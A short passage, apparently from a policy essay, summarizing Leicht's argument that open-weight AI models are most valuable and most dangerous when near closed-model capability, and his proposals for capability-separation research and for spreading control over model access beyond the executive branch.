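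An open model is most valuable as insurance when it is nearly as good as the closed one, but publishing it is also most dangerous then. Leicht does not think open-source advocates can win by ignoring this danger. He wants them to support research on separating dangerous abilities from general ones, and he wants Congress, civilian agencies and independent evaluators to share the power the executive now holds. His proposals would make it harder for one official to cut off access to a model and easier for outsiders to find out why it was cut off, though they would not make open weights safe.
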